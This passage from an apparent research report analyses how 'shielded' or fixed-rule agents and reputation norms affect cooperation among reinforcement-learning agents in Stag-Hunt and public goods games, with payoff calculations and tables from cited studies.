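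If the shielded partner leaves, an agent that cooperated because of that partner should stop once cooperation no longer increases its reward. But if the agent learned to cooperate through shared weights, it may keep cooperating with any agent, even one that exploits it, until further training changes its policy.

### Agents with separate owners

Different companies' agents would not normally share weights, because each company would have to let the others' training change its product. The Markov Stag-Hunt result with separate networks, where hunting increased but reward didn't, is therefore the relevant one for them. A single owner can train a whole fleet on shared weights, but can usually shield every agent too. The large effect of policy sharing thus comes from a setting where partial shielding is rarely necessary.

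Shielding one's own agent can still be worthwhile in Stag-Hunt. While the partner keeps playing Hare, the shielded agent earns −1 per game, 3 less than the 2 it would earn if both played Hare. Once the partner switches to Stag, the shielded agent earns 5, 3 more than if both played Hare. If the partner takes 100 games to switch, the agent needs another 100 to recover the loss. But the partner may never learn to switch, or may leave before the loss is recovered.

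In the five-player public goods game with f = 1.5, a lone shielded agent earns 0.3 instead of 1 for as long as it plays. Four owners could agree to shield their agents and earn 1.2 each. But any of them could raise its payoff to 1.9 by secretly switching its shield off, so the agreement would need inspections or penalties.

### Norms that only some agents follow

Agents that always contribute are easy to exploit because they treat contributors and free riders alike. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studied fixed agents that cooperate selectively. These agents resemble a few hard-shielded agents in a larger population because they follow a fixed rule while the others learn freely, though they aren't shielded learners themselves.

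Ten agents met in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. A central system labelled each agent good or bad after every encounter, and an agent earned a good label by cooperating with a good partner or refusing a bad one. When all ten agents were Q-learners, they mostly learned to refuse everyone despite this norm. The researchers then replaced some of them with fixed reciprocators, which cooperated only with good partners. Once reciprocators made up about 20 per cent of the population, the learners reliably switched to cooperating and mostly adopted the same reciprocal strategy.

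A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Cooperating with a good partner reduces a learner's payoff by 1 but earns it a good label for the next encounter. If a share s of its potential partners are reciprocators, that label adds 5s to its payoff on average, so cooperating is worthwhile when s is above 20 per cent. In a population of ten, one reciprocator makes up 11 per cent of a learner's potential partners and two make up 22 per cent. The reciprocators change the learners' incentives, which unconditional cooperators would not do.

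The result depends on reliable labels. When the agents also had to learn how to judge one another, replacing half of them with fixed reciprocators produced only 30 per cent cooperation among the learners. Adding a reward for strategies that would do well when played against themselves raised cooperation to 80 per cent.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a single learning agent can also start cooperation among agents that normally defect but take their partners' reputations into account. The learning agent cooperated often enough to pass the others' reputation threshold, and they began to cooperate with it and later with one another. When it was at the hub of a network, gossip quickly spread its good reputation to the rest. Because the other agents already had a rule for responding to reputation, this is weaker evidence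 about how selfish learners would behave.

Reputation norms can also spread cooperation to games where it does harm. Orzan and colleagues added fixed norm-followers to their pool of ten agents and gave every agent a noisy reading of the multiplier. The table shows the average share of cooperative actions over 20 runs with the reputation system on.

| True multiplier | No norm-followers | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
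|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 29% | 34% | 37% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 41% | 64% | 76% | 98% |
| 3.5 | 65% | 55% | 83% | 87% | 100% |

Cooperation at a multiplier of 0.5 doubled, although contributing in that game reduces the pair's total payoff. How much the learners changed is unclear. The paper describes the average as covering both agents in play, which would include the norm-followers. But a norm-follower cooperates only if it reads the multiplier as at least 1, and with the stated noise that would happen only 60 per cent of the time when the true multiplier is 1.5. With nine norm-followers in a pool of ten, average cooperation should be at most about 64 per cent, far below the reported 98 per cent. Either the average covers only the learners or the software differs from the published description.

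A shield could enforce a selective norm if it had a sensor for a partner's reputation or past actions. In a public goods game with five players, however, an agent can't withhold its contribution from one free rider without also withholding it from everyone else. Suppose three shielded agents contribute only if both unshielded agents did so in the previous round. At f = 1.5, these are the long-run payoffs for one unshielded agent:

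| Own choice | The other unshielded agent contributes | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Refuse | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The shields have turned the dilemma into a Stag-Hunt. Contributing is now an equilibrium for the two unshielded agents, but each does better by contributing only if the other contributes more than about 78 per cent of the time. Untrained agents would start well below that and gradually learn to refuse. With only two shielded agents, an unshielded agent would still do better by refusing, even if all the other unshielded agents contributed.
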